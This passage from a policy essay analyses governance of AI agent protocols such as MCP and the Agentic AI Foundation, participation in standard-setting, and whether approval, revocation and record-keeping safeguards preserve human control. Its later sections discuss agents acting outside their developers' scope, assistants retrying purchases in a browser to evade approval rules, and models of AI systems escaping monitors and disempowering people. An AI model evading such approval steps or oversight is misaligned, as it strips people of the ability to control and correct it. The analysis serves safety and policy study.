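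Commercial interest could push in the same direction. Marro and Torr warn that closed models may favour services that have deals with the models' makers, and that lock-in could move from the platform to the agent. If the traveller's assistant does all the translating, holds her logins and remembers her preferences, she may find it easier to change airlines but harder to change assistants.

The preference for familiar technology is not fixed, however. A developer can name the protocol she wants and give the model its specification. Models trained before November 2024 had no training data on MCP, yet AI tools were soon helping to write servers for it. Bun's port doesn't settle the question, because it went from a rare language to a much more common one. A large port from a common language to a rare one would be a better test.

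### Which design choices become easier to change

| Design choice | Effect of adaptable agents |
|---|---|
| Message format and names of methods or fields | Much easier to change, because software can rewrite both sides and translate in the meantime |
| Format of logs | Easier to change, but nobody can add details that the log never recorded |
| Field for a price limit or approval rule | Easier to add, but no easier to get others to honour |
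| What a signature covers | Easier to redesign, but everyone who checks it has to accept the new form |
| Whose signatures count | Hardly easier, because each relying party decides whom to trust |
| Who pays for a wrong purchase | No easier, because contracts and laws decide it |

Most of the choices that affect human control are in the lower rows. The upper rows matter too, because people often can't use a safeguard until a new message format exists. An airline that wanted to support an approval rule could probably have an AI system add it in an afternoon.

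Marro and Torr still consider early choices important. They want developers to agree on conventions for permissions, security and interfaces while the field is still young, including signed documents that state what each agent may do, because badly coordinated translation would create hidden dependencies of its own that later developers would have to untangle.

Weaker lock-in would also weaken good rules along with bad ones. A protocol's safeguard has more effect when it is hard to avoid, and an assistant that can use any protocol can easily avoid it. If AP2 required a spending limit and a rival protocol did not, a developer who found limits inconvenient could switch within days.

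Adaptable agents can remove the technical obstacle to switching standards without giving firms a reason to switch, if the new standard protects users at some cost to the firms. Suppose the new standard includes an approval rule that loses a few sales, so that in the tipping-point model it is worth 9 to a firm instead of 13, while the old one is still worth 10. With cheap rewriting (*c* = 1) and good translation (*t* = 0.9), the tipping point is 1, so a firm at best breaks even by switching, and only after all the others have switched.

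If a law or a card network imposed a penalty of slightly more than 4 on each firm that stayed on the old standard, even the first firm would gain by switching. Without translation, the penalty would have to exceed 22, because the first firm to switch would lose contact with all its partners. Adaptable agents would therefore do little to make a safeguard spread by itself, but they could greatly reduce the penalty needed to require one late.

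## Who takes part in setting agent standards

Before a law or a card network can penalise firms for ignoring an approval rule, somebody has to write the rule into a standard. Suppose a consumer group wants MCP to include a field for the traveller's instruction, "if the fare exceeds $400, ask me". Its engineer would have to do the following:

1. She writes a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP) and posts it publicly. Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced SEPs in July 2025 as the main way for anyone to propose a change.
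2. She finds a sponsor among the people who already run parts of the project. The lead of a working group on the subject can close her proposal, but must give reasons, and she can appeal.
3. The core maintainers, who steer the specification and meet every two weeks, vote on it.
4. If they approve it, either of MCP's two lead maintainers can still veto it.

Openness means that anyone may read and comment, and MCP is very open in this sense. Participation means that people can contribute in practice. To contribute to MCP, an engineer needs to know the protocol well, find a sponsor and have an employer who pays for her time. Power is the ability to decide and to remove those who decide. A consumer group has no such power in MCP, however good its proposal is.

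Political scientists use a related distinction to judge whether people have reason to accept an authority's decisions. Fritz Scharpf separated input from output legitimacy in work on the European Union, and Vivien Schmidt later added the process in between, which she calls throughput. Bucknall and colleagues apply all three to agent protocols:

- **Input legitimacy** depends on whether the people affected can make their views count. MCP gains some by letting anyone submit a SEP.
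- **Process legitimacy** depends on whether the procedure is transparent and the people who run it are accountable. MCP's public development helps, but the community has no way to remove its leaders.
- **Output legitimacy** depends on whether the results serve the people affected. MCP's rule against reusing credentials from one authorisation server at another protects the traveller, although she had no say in it.

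Bucknall and colleagues draw on Schmidt's argument that a poor process can undermine the legitimacy that comes from participation and from results, so people may distrust even a good security rule if they cannot see why its makers adopted it. Bucknall and colleagues do not judge MCP's own results.

### MCP's lead maintainers

In early December 2026 the Model Context Protocol governance page listed two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, and six core maintainers. The leads appoint and remove the core maintainers and can veto any decision. The project describes this arrangement with the open-source term "Benevolent Dictator for Life".

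Model Context Protocol's contributor rules describe the lead role as a lifetime appointment for founders, but one of the two founders, Justin Spahr-Summers, has already stepped down. Delimarsky took the second post in April 2026. When it announced the change, Model Context Protocol (2026) said its governance model was meant to stop any one person from becoming a bottleneck. The core maintainers can declare a lead unable to serve, and the remaining lead then appoints a successor, but nobody can vote out a lead whose decisions they oppose.

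Only the leads may propose a change to these rules, but an amendment also needs the votes of two-thirds of the core maintainers and the approval of LF Projects, a Linux Foundation company. Bucknall and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they conclude that any decision to make MCP more accountable rests with two people. However, the leads can replace the core maintainers, which weakens the check their vote provides.

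In *Governance Succession and Amendment Procedures*, Soria Parra (2025) rejected letting every maintainer propose amendments because it could make the governance unstable, and electing new leads because it could be slow and disruptive during a handover. He also chose a minimum comment period of five days over one of 30 days, and says five days allows for at least one meeting of the core maintainers. But they meet every two weeks, so a five-day period can begin and end between meetings.

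Seats in MCP belong to individuals rather than to their employers, which should prevent capture by any one organisation, according to Model Context Protocol. The contributor rules similarly require a new member to have two sponsors from different organisations, although a single core or lead maintainer can also sponsor someone. The ordinary route from first contribution to core maintainer takes at least 14 months, but the leads can appoint someone directly. In October 2026, Bucknall and colleagues found that every lead and core maintainer worked for one of the eight companies that dominate the Agentic AI Foundation.

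### The foundation's eight platinum members

Those companies are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They are the AAIF's platinum members, and its charter allows no more than eight. The governing board controls the budget and reviews proposals to add projects, while the technical committee oversees the foundation's technical vision. The prices below, which the Agentic AI Foundation listed in October 2026, are for organisations that already belong to the Linux Foundation:

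| Tier | Listed price | Governing board | Technical committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000, but not available | One seat each, eight in all | One seat each, eight in all |
| Gold | $200,000 | One seat for the whole tier | None |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by number of employees | None | None |
| Associate (approved nonprofits, universities and government bodies) | Free | None | None |

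In February 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced 18 new gold members, including JPMorgan Chase and American Express. Four more had joined by May, according to TechIntelPro's *Agentic AI Foundation Expands to 190 Member Organizations* (2026). At the listed prices, these 22 companies would together pay $4.4 million, while the eight platinum members, which hold eight of the nine board seats, would pay $2.8 million.

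Other Linux Foundation projects also sell membership in tiers, but they distribute board seats more widely. Bucknall and colleagues compare the AAIF with the PyTorch Foundation, which hosts software for building AI models, and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines. The PyTorch Foundation and the CNCF both give silver members up to three board seats and reserve others for technical bodies. The CNCF also has two seats for people who work on its projects.

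Applying their formulas to the AAIF's membership shows how much this matters. With 22 gold members and more than 100 silver ones, the results are:

| Rule | Platinum | Gold | Silver | Others | Platinum share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAIF | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 89% |
| CNCF formula | 8 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 44% |
| PyTorch formula | 8 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 40% |

Under either of the other formulas, the platinum members could not pass a decision by simple majority without someone else's vote.

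The CNCF also has a separate advisory board for organisations that use its software but do not sell it. The AAIF has no such board, though airlines and hotels would qualify for one. The CNCF's charter commits it to neutrality and rejects "pay-to-play" decisions, whereas the AAIF's charter has no section on values and no policy on conflicts of interest.

Bucknall and colleagues also found a provision that neither of the other charters has. During a three-year start-up period, a platinum member that has contributed a project can veto charter amendments, new policies, additional projects and any increase in the platinum cap. They say Anthropic, Block and OpenAI hold this veto. Google might also have a claim to one, since A2A joined in August, although it came through the Linux Foundation. If the start-up period runs from the AAIF's launch, it ends in December 2028.

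Some people also hold positions at several levels. One of MCP's lead maintainers chairs the technical committee, a core maintainer co-chairs it, and another core maintainer sits on both the committee and the board. Bucknall and colleagues do not allege abuse, but they worry that leaders could favour their employers' products and refuse safeguards, and that outsiders could do little about it.

Nalley (2026), a director at Amazon Web Services who chairs the foundation's board, makes the foundation's case in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*. He writes that it exists to keep MCP and its other projects from developing under the proprietary control of a few companies. Anyone can watch the technical committee's meetings, which the foundation records. Seven working groups, including ones on identity and on traceability, are open to members of every tier. He presents the shared gold seat as a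 commitment to "inclusive, community-driven governance".

Most of this provides openness or participation, but the working groups send their proposals to the board and the technical committee, where the platinum members decide. Nalley wrote in February that platinum and gold members chaired the groups. By October, the membership page also offered silver members the chance to chair one, but the platinum cap had not changed.

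Nalley's best evidence is MCP Apps, an extension that lets tools display forms and charts inside a conversation. OpenAI and Anthropic developed it together, partly from an independent project called MCP-UI, and launched it on 26 January 2026. He credits the move to neutral governance with making this possible, which seems doubtful because the companies had published the proposal in November 2025, before the foundation existed. The example does show that outsiders' work can become official when the largest companies want it.

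### Leaders chosen by lot

The IETF has no members, and anyone can join its mailing lists and working groups. It avoids formal votes. The chair of a working group judges whether there is "rough consensus", sometimes by asking people in the room to hum. Other bodies also let people comment on drafts, but the IETF is unusual in how it chooses its leaders:

1. Each year, people who take part regularly can volunteer for the nominating committee. Attending three of the last five meetings is one way to qualify, and online attendance counts.
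2. A public random procedure picks ten of the volunteers, with at most two from any one employer.
3. The committee chooses people for the bodies that approve standards, set the long-term technical direction and run the organisation. Another body has to confirm each choice.
4. The leaders mostly serve two-year terms.
5. If 20 qualified participants sign a petition, a recall committee formed in the same random way can remove a leader by a three-quarters majority.

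The limit of two places per employer matters because companies pay many people to take part. Without it, a company that employed 30% of the volunteers would have about a 62% chance of getting three or more of the ten places in the draw.

| Body | Who chooses its leaders | How others can remove them |
|---|---|---|
| IETF | A randomly drawn committee, with confirmation by another body | A randomly drawn recall committee, or not reappointing them |
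| Kubernetes | Active contributors elect a seven-member steering committee | They can vote for someone else after two years |
| PyTorch | A lead maintainer heads the project, as in MCP | A supermajority of core maintainers can remove the lead |
| MCP | The remaining lead appoints a successor | No procedure, unless a lead cannot serve |
| AAIF | Platinum companies appoint eight directors; gold members elect one | The wider community has no procedure |

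The IETF's openness has limits. In research cited by Bucknall and colleagues, the most influential 10% of contributors wrote 32% to 42% of its draft standards from 2010 to 2019. Some critics see corporate capture because participants speak "as individuals" while companies pay their salaries. Drawing committee members at random from volunteers cannot correct this if most volunteers are such employees, because the committee will resemble the volunteers.

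### Consumer groups, unions and safety researchers

Anyone can join the IETF, but civil society groups (nonprofits, unions and campaigners) may stay away because of how it works. Cath's ethnography, the subject of her 2023 report *Loud Men Talking Loudly*, found that confrontational working practices there put off people from nonprofits and made their contributions count for less. Newcomers also have to follow long technical arguments by email and know whom to approach informally before a meeting.

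The IETF's sister organisation for research has had a group on human rights since 2015. The group wrote the human rights guidance in RFC 8280 and its successor, and its participants have reviewed draft protocols. A research group cannot approve or block a standard, so protocol designers can ignore its reviews. The IETF waives fees for online participants who cannot pay, but a campaigner still needs months to follow one protocol, and the waiver does not change how people argue.

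The EU helps to fund European organisations that represent consumers, environmental interests and trade unions in standards work, and EU law requires standards bodies to encourage such groups to take part. A joint committee of two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, is writing the technical standards for the AI Act, including one on logging. ANEC, which represents consumers, and the European Trade Union Confederation can attend meetings and comment on drafts, but only the national standards bodies vote.

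Corporate Europe Observatory reported in January 2025 that 55% of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies and about 9%, or 13 people, from civil society. The group campaigns against corporate lobbying, so it is not neutral, and a head count does not show who influences a text. But 13 people cannot follow every working group of a committee that writes several standards at once, so funding had let civil society organisations take part without giving them numbers or votes.

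The United States has relied on requests for comment. NIST received around 650 emailed responses to its concept paper on agent identity, most with dozens of pages of attachments, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026). NIST has published a summary, which helps people who could never read the originals. The NCCoE now accepts comments at any time, and anyone can apply to join the group that advises on the project.

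The comments seem to have had some effect. The concept paper had left consumers' agents for later, but the project now covers them. NIST also drew on the responses for its August post, which warns that people who receive too many approval requests will click "allow" without thinking. Most commenters wanted to adapt existing standards, though a minority wanted something new, and NIST has so far followed the majority.

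Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity work, described the responses to the concept paper as coming "from across industry". One was *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) from SpruceID, which builds digital wallets and credentials. The Technology Policy Institute names Okta, Cloudflare and Ericsson among the companies that answered a separate American request for comments, on agent security. These companies know the subject, and many also sell identity products that a standard could require.

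A few responses raised a different concern. *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* points out that an agent can log in correctly, stay within its authority, record everything it does and still cause serious harm. It proposes making a certificate of safe behaviour part of an agent's identity and requiring that certificate before deployment. NIST's October tenets deal mainly with identity, access and records, so the proposal has had little effect so far.

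Researchers concerned with AI safety have mostly influenced agent protocols from outside, by publishing proposals and criticism. Examples include Chan and colleagues' work on agent IDs and the governance analysis, one of whose authors works for the Cooperative AI Foundation. Tobin South, who had proposed authenticated delegation, became more directly involved in standards work when he led an October 2025 white paper on agent identity for the OpenID Foundation. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, joined the AAIF as a silver member in February 2026, along with the Decentralization Research Center. Silver members can join the working groups on identity and traceability but have no vote on the board.

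Even with a vote, civil society groups might not have enough influence. Privacy advocates belonged to the W3C group on Do Not Track, but they could not keep advertisers from leaving or make websites obey the signal. Civil society groups have more influence where a law will give the standard force, as in Europe, or where the companies that must adopt it are already taking part.

| Barrier | What bodies have tried | Result so far |
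|---|---|---|
| Time | NIST's summary of comments and rolling deadlines | Easier to follow, but replying still takes expert staff |
| Fees | IETF waivers, free AAIF associate membership | People can attend, but AAIF associates have no vote |
| Expertise | EU funding for consumer and union organisations | Experts in the room, but few of them and no vote |
| Working culture | The IETF's human-rights research group | Published guidance and reviews, none of them binding |

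### Whether small groups are faster and safer

The strongest defence of MCP's structure is that a small group can fix problems quickly. MCP added authorisation rules four months after its launch and revised them three times in the following 16 months, whereas the IETF took four years and 28 drafts to finish TLS 1.3. Europe's AI standards committee fell so far behind that in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC, which have formal rules on participation, asked a small drafting group to finish six late standards and allowed publication without the usual final vote.

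Some of the time the IETF spent on TLS 1.3 made the protocol safer. While TLS 1.3 was still a draft, academic cryptographers found that a proposed login feature would have let an attacker impersonate a user, and the working group fixed the problem before publication. By contrast, MCP recommended dynamic client registration in March 2025 and replaced it that November, after developers had built it into their servers. A small group can publish and correct a standard quickly, but each correction takes more work once others have adopted the mistake.

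Bucknall and colleagues take seriously the possibility that a concentrated group is better for security, since its leaders could put safeguards first without having to win over everyone. Chrome did this for web encryption when it labelled unencrypted pages "Not secure". But Google also had a reason to want encryption, while the companies behind MCP have mixed incentives to support approval steps and audit trails. MCP's leaders could have made authentication mandatory but have left it optional. When OX Security asked for a stricter default for local servers, Anthropic declined, and the maintainers updated the security policy to explain that position. Their reasons may be good, but the case shows that leaders who can impose a safeguard may still choose not to.

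Another defence is that anyone unhappy with MCP can copy it and start a rival. This does little to protect the traveller, who does not write protocols. Bucknall and colleagues also object that people other than contributors have an interest in how MCP works.

The argument about speed justifies some features of the present structure better than others. A small core group, working groups with delegated authority and a lead who can break a deadlock all save time, but making leads impossible to remove saves almost none. PyTorch's lead maintainer also has the final say, but a supermajority of its core maintainers can remove that person. A 30-day comment period would delay the rare changes to the governance rules, but not changes to the protocol. An advisory board of companies that use agent protocols but don't sell them need not slow releases either.

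Protecting founders for a few years is easier to justify. If founders had no veto, a newcomer could join a young foundation, recruit allies and turn a project against the people who built it. But the standards are also easiest to change in those years. The AAIF could give silver members or consumer groups a board seat by amending its charter, but until the start-up period ends, Anthropic, Block or OpenAI could each veto the amendment alone.

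## Whether early standards would preserve human control

A board seat at the AAIF would help consumer groups only if agent standards can protect the people they represent. The case that they can has five premises:

1. Designs differ in how far people stay answerable for agents and able to intervene.
2. The defaults in a design shape what developers, companies and users do.
3. Most consequential agent activity will pass through the standards.
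4. The standards that spread early will last.
5. Formal hooks, such as a named principal or a way to withdraw permission, give people real control.

If all five premises are true, the people who write protocols now will largely determine how much control others have over agents later. If each premise independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true would be about one in three.

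Designs clearly differ in how much control they give people. A wallet that enforces a signed $120 limit leaves the traveller with more control than an x402 payment that nobody has to approve. Defaults have an effect when they are hard to avoid and the other party enforces them. Early choices about whom to trust tend to last, although AI tools have made message formats much easier to replace. It is less clear whether the standards will cover enough of what agents do, or whether their formal mechanisms for human control will give people control in practice.

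### Activity outside the standards

An agent can act without using any agent protocol, often for ordinary reasons:

| Route | Example | Why the safeguards may not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | The assistant logs in to the airline's website as the traveller and clicks "buy" | The airline receives what looks like a person's visit, with no mandate or agent identity |
| Shell (typed commands) | A coding agent deletes a company's booking database | The agent instructs the machine it runs on, and no other company has to accept the request |
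| Private channel | A hotel chain's agents set room prices together in a format of their own | Nobody outside the chain takes part |

Standards have the most effect where an agent needs another party's agreement. A wallet can refuse a payment and an airline can refuse a token, whatever the agent's developer intended. Most purchases involve a bank or card network, so payment standards are the most likely to be widely applied. But if an assistant types the traveller's card number into a web page, her bank may treat the purchase as one she made herself.

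Stein's counts of agent tools include public MCP servers but not browser sessions, shell commands or private connections, so they cannot show what share of agents' work goes through MCP. Several times in 2026, agents under test acted outside the scope their developers had set, so agents may not keep to the protocol their developer chooses.

A standard could cover a high share of agents' actions and still not preserve human control if the risky actions bypassed it. Suppose agents make 10,000 purchases, 100 of which should trigger a request for approval, and 80% of all purchases go through a standard with an approval rule. The rule would be expected to catch 80 of the 100. If assistants respond to half of those requests by retrying the purchase in a browser, the rule catches only 40, even though the standard still covers almost 80% of all purchases.

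Some of the most consequential decisions agents make involve no outside system. If an insurer's agent rejects a claim, the customer may just receive a letter. The agent might use MCP to request her file, but the protocol gives her no way to question the decision. The best-known argument that people could lose control gradually is mainly about decisions like this, made inside companies and governments.

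### When institutions need people less

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call this process gradual disempowerment, in contrast to an abrupt takeover by AI systems. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The economy, culture and states now serve human interests to some extent.
2. One reason is explicit control, such as voting and choosing what to buy.
3. Another is that institutions need people to function. A government that depends on taxpayers and soldiers has to keep enough of them willing to cooperate.
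4. As AI systems replace human labour and thought, institutions need people less, and explicit control weakens too.
5. Losses in one area cause losses in others, because those with economic power can influence politics and culture.
6. The loss of human influence could become impossible to reverse.

Named principals and revocation rights are explicit controls. If the argument is right, such controls become more valuable but harder to enforce as institutions' need for people declines. Airline staff can strike because the airline cannot fly without them, whereas a traveller who revokes her assistant's permission depends on the airline to honour the revocation. Kulveit and colleagues consider rules that require human oversight mostly a stopgap, because competition penalises organisations that supervise their AI systems strictly.

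Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, expresses a related idea as a bargaining model. People and AI systems divide a fixed stock of resources. Let *h* be the share people need to be as well off as they were before AI, *i* the fraction of their output that AI systems could still produce without people, and *c* the cost people could impose if cooperation broke down, as a fraction of what the AI systems could produce. If the AI systems do not care about people at all, people can keep their earlier standard of living only if

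```
h < (1 − i) + c
```

Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, so people need only a quarter of them (*h* = 0.25). If AI systems could produce 60% of their output alone, their dependence on people would be worth 0.4, which is enough because it exceeds *h*. If they could produce 90% alone, it would be worth only 0.1, and people would also need to be able to impose a loss of more than 0.15.

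Revocation could be one source of that cost, if banks, hosting companies and model providers all acted on it. But in the model, *c* is the cost divided by what AI systems can produce. If a cutoff costs them 20 units, *c* is 0.2 when they could produce 100 units and 0.02 when they could produce 1,000. A revocation system that protects people in 2030 might therefore protect them much less in 2040, even if every part of it still worked.

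The model treats people as one party and AI systems as another, and Mohseni assumes that AI systems will become more independent. The formula also covers only AI systems that are indifferent to people. Mohseni concludes that once people have lost their leverage, their position depends on alignment, meaning how well AI systems' goals match human interests. Recording an agent's actions in a protocol field does not align its goals with those interests.

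Mohseni also finds that leverage belongs to whoever controls something the AI systems cannot get elsewhere, and that everyone else then depends on how that group treats them. In agent payments, a card network that can cut off a dishonest agent has this leverage, but the traveller has it only if the network acts on her complaint.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online essay whose author calls it "very rough", gives reasons to doubt that everyone would lose power. Even if wages disappeared, some people would still own companies and land, AI systems could invest on their behalf, and governments could tax any income that AI systems earned. Unless the AI systems are misaligned, the author expects power to concentrate in a small group of owners and officials. The author guesses that everyone losing power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned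 AI.

If power became concentrated in this way, agents might remain under human control while most people lost influence over them. A standard that strengthened the principal's control would then give the owners more power, because they would be the principals. Standards that let customers and outsiders check an agent's actions would help everyone else more.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that worsens the harm but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as conflict and collective action. They therefore describe a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. The history of standards partly supports this objection. Google dropped Web Environment Integrity after public criticism, but its critics could read the proposal and see what it would do. Opposition may be harder when an insurer quietly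 stops reviewing its agent's decisions, because the insurer publishes nothing comparable.

### When a formal hook gives real control

Britain's monarch has to approve every act of Parliament, but no monarch has refused since 1708, and the approval no longer gives them any practical say. A formal step can therefore outlast the control it once gave. The example doesn't show that control slips away unnoticed, because Parliament won its power through civil war and revolution.

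Competition could do the same to approval steps for agents. Suppose two travel agencies use agents to rebook customers after cancelled flights. The first asks each customer before it books a seat, while the second got permission for all changes at sign-up. Seats sell out in minutes, so the second agency's customers get home first. The first agency then adds a similar permission, valid for a year, to its sign-up form. Every booking record still contains a genuine approval from the customer, but the customer may have given it months before the booking.

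*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes the same process in government. Institutions that see human judgment as slow and expensive gradually remove it, and people lose the ability to judge for themselves. People keep their votes and formal authority even after the real decisions are being made elsewhere. This is a theoretical argument about the future, with no measurement of how fast the process might happen.

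People may have little influence even when agents still ask for their approval. Frequent requests cause fatigue, and people may also come to trust an agent that is usually right. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only give advice gains power as its user stops second-guessing it. A test before launch may show that no single answer can do much harm, but the harm an answer can do grows with the user's trust. Similarly, an approval step that worked in its first month may no longer work after two years of good recommendations.

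The named principal may also not be the person affected by the agent's decision. When the insurer's agent rejects a claim, naming the insurer as principal tells the customer whom to sue, but only the insurer has the right to pause the agent or revoke its permission. Similarly, if the traveller books through her employer's assistant, her employer may hold that authority and receive the records. Because the protocol gives rights only to the principal, whether the customer or traveller can challenge an agent's decision depends on the law or a contract.

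Law can also override a protocol. In May 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because they might be evidence in *The New York Times*'s copyright case. The delete button worked as designed, but the order overrode it until that September. A court could similarly order an operator to keep an agent's records after the traveller had withdrawn her permission. An override can also help her, as when European law lets her return shoes that her agent bought by mistake, even though every signature on the purchase was valid.

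An organisation may also keep the right to stop an agent but be unable to do without it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a company can retain legal authority and physical access while losing any workable alternative. Suppose an airline once had 400 people who could each rebook ten passengers an hour, but an agent now does this work and 20 people supervise it. A storm strands 50,000 passengers and the agent starts making serious mistakes. Someone can revoke its access in a second, but the old team would have needed 12.5 hours to rebook everyone. The 20 supervisors would need 250 hours, so the airline would probably leave the agent running.

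The paper recommends independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and tested procedures for switching over. A protocol cannot supply any of these. A regulator checking whether the airline could really stop its agent would learn more from a one-day drill in which staff worked without it than from the revocation rules.

### Two invented standards over ten years

Suppose two standards for agent purchases and bookings launch in 2027, and each handles half of the traffic. Both have fields for a named principal, a check that permission is still valid, and a record filed with an outside custodian. The first, Strict, requires the shop or airline to reject a request that lacks any of the three. The second, Loose, makes all three optional.

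Strict's requirements cost something. Shops lose sales when a permission check fails, and operators have to pay the custodian. Competition can weaken Strict in two ways, because companies can move to Loose and because Strict's maintainers can grant exemptions to stop them leaving. Suppose that 10% of Strict's remaining traffic moves to Loose each year, and that each year the maintainers exempt 10% of the actions that still need an outside record, starting with small purchases. Suppose also that 10% of Loose's traffic has outside records throughout, because large customers insist on them. The second row shows what happens if both yearly rates are 2% instead:

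| Yearly rate of departures and exemptions | Strict's share of traffic in 2037 | Traffic with an outside record under Strict | Traffic with an outside record under Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 6% | 8% |
| 2% | 41% | 33% | 6% |

The last two columns are percentages of all traffic. In 2027, the figures were 50% under Strict and 5% under Loose.

At the higher rate, Strict, which requires outside records, ends up with fewer of them than the standard that makes them optional. At the lower rate, Strict keeps most of its original effect. The rates are invented, but the comparison shows that the effect of a mandatory safeguard depends on how hard it is to leave the standard.

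The three safeguards would probably not weaken equally:

| Safeguard | Strict after ten years | Loose after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Named principal | Still required, though often the assistant's operator and not its user | Common, because shops and banks want someone to bill |
| Revocation | Still required, though checks may become less frequent to save time | Common for payments, where banks bear some of the losses, and less common elsewhere |
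| Outside record | Required for large purchases, with many exemptions | Rare unless a large customer demands it |

Outside records have the least commercial support, but the other safeguards partly depend on them. Mohseni's model of competition among AI systems helps explain why. In the model, systems that keep more resources for themselves spread unless the expected penalty is large enough to cancel the advantage. The same reasoning applies to companies. If an operator gains 5% in revenue by ignoring revocations and loses 20% if caught, cheating is profitable only when the chance of detection is below 25%. If outside records raise that chance from 10% to 50%, the expected penalty rises from 2% of revenue to 10%, which is more than the operator gains by cheating.

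In Mohseni's model, if the monitors come from the same population as the systems they monitor, detection becomes less likely as bad systems spread, and beyond a tipping point the bad systems take over. He recommends using monitors from outside that population. A custodian that relied on the operators' own AI models to check their records would not follow this recommendation.

If a law made all three safeguards compulsory for everyone in 2032, companies on Strict would have little to change apart from the exemptions. Companies on Loose would have to start filling in fields that already exist, which might take months, whereas a standard without the fields would need a redesign first. By 2037, Strict's advantage would mainly be having records from 2027 to 2032, which nobody could reconstruct. Without a law, the advantage would depend on how hard Strict was to leave, which its writers can influence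 but not control.

### Whether law should come first

The comparison supports focusing on legislation. Law determines who pays for a wrong purchase, it applies to agents that use no protocol, and companies cannot avoid it by switching to another message format. Global Privacy Control is a precedent because its force came from California law. A law could also give the insurer's customer a right to have a person review her claim, which no protocol field can do.

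Standards still matter because a legislature needs something specific to require. Bucknall and colleagues observe that the measures that made HTTPS widespread can work for agents only after someone has defined a safeguard and put it into the specification, and that nobody has done this for many critical security features. Once a standard includes the safeguard, several countries can write that standard into their rules, which *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) calls regulatory interoperability. An optional field for an outside record takes little work to add and would let a later law take effect sooner.

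Law can also be slow or easy to reverse. Faveri and colleagues recount that President Biden's 2023 AI order directed NIST to develop guidelines for safe and trustworthy systems, and that the Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025, less than fifteen months later. Canada's proposed AI law lapsed when Parliament's session ended. The EU postponed its AI logging requirements before they took effect. A widely used default can survive a change of government, but the companies that maintain it can also change it.

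Mohseni argues that laws could still bind AI systems after people had lost their leverage only if whoever enforced them cared about people, or if the constraint were part of the AI systems themselves. The same applies to Strict's rules, which depend on companies that can drop them. For the next several years, while courts and banks still consist of people who can refuse, a law that uses fields in a widely adopted standard seems the most practical option. Once those fields exist, a campaigner with limited time should probably work on the law.

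### Whether it is too early to choose

Engineers may also standardize the wrong design. Bucknall and colleagues note that people's vulnerability to scams changes little over time, but developers update the models behind agents every few months, so the weaknesses a protocol must allow for keep changing. An approval rule suited to 2026 models could be a nuisance by 2030. OSI shows the risk of completing a specification before testing it in use.

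*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds a reason to wait. If people lose influence slowly, they will understand the problem much better as it develops, and may have capable AI systems to help them respond. By contrast, they might notice a sudden takeover too late.

Mohseni's model supports acting earlier. A party that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms, and any later agreement will reflect its greater power. He concludes that mechanisms to bind AI systems to future terms are most likely to work if people build them while they can still halt the move to more independent systems. Even then, the mechanisms must hold against AI systems that may later outwit whoever enforces them. The model concerns AI systems far more capable than today's, so it gives only indirect support for choosing a payment format in 2026.

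The likely harm from waiting, mainly missing records and entrenched trust arrangements, is a better guide to when to set agent standards. A poor rule about how often to ask for approval is easier to replace if it is a setting that users or regulators can change. It would make sense to agree early on the fields for a principal, a limit, a revocation check and a record, and to leave the rules for using them open to revision. Waiting may help in one respect, because the founders' veto over the AAIF's charter should expire in December 2028.

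### Whether human controls hold back useful automation

The essay also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. It argues that people can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that refusing to hand control to well-aligned, more capable AI systems could be a serious mistake. On this view, a standard that keeps people involved could make everyone worse off.

Suppose an agent makes one wrong payment in every 1,000, and human reviewers catch it but also block five correct ones. The review is worthwhile only if a wrong payment costs more than five times as much as blocking a correct one. That is plausible for a house purchase but not for a train ticket. If the agent improves to one error in 10,000 and the reviewers still block five correct payments in every 1,000, a wrong payment has to cost more than fifty times as much.

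A named principal, a revocation check and an outside record are less open to this objection, because none of them requires a person to approve individual actions. An agent could make a million purchases under Strict without waiting for approval. The records would also provide evidence about whether the agent was good enough to deserve more freedom. The essay's argument depends on such evidence, because it assumes that people can tell when an AI system is aligned.

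These safeguards also have drawbacks. Permission checks slow each request slightly, and records can expose private information. Revoking a good agent's permission halfway through booking connecting flights can leave a traveller with only one leg of the trip. A standard could reduce that harm by requiring agents to report unfinished work when they lose permission, so that the traveller can complete or cancel the booking herself.
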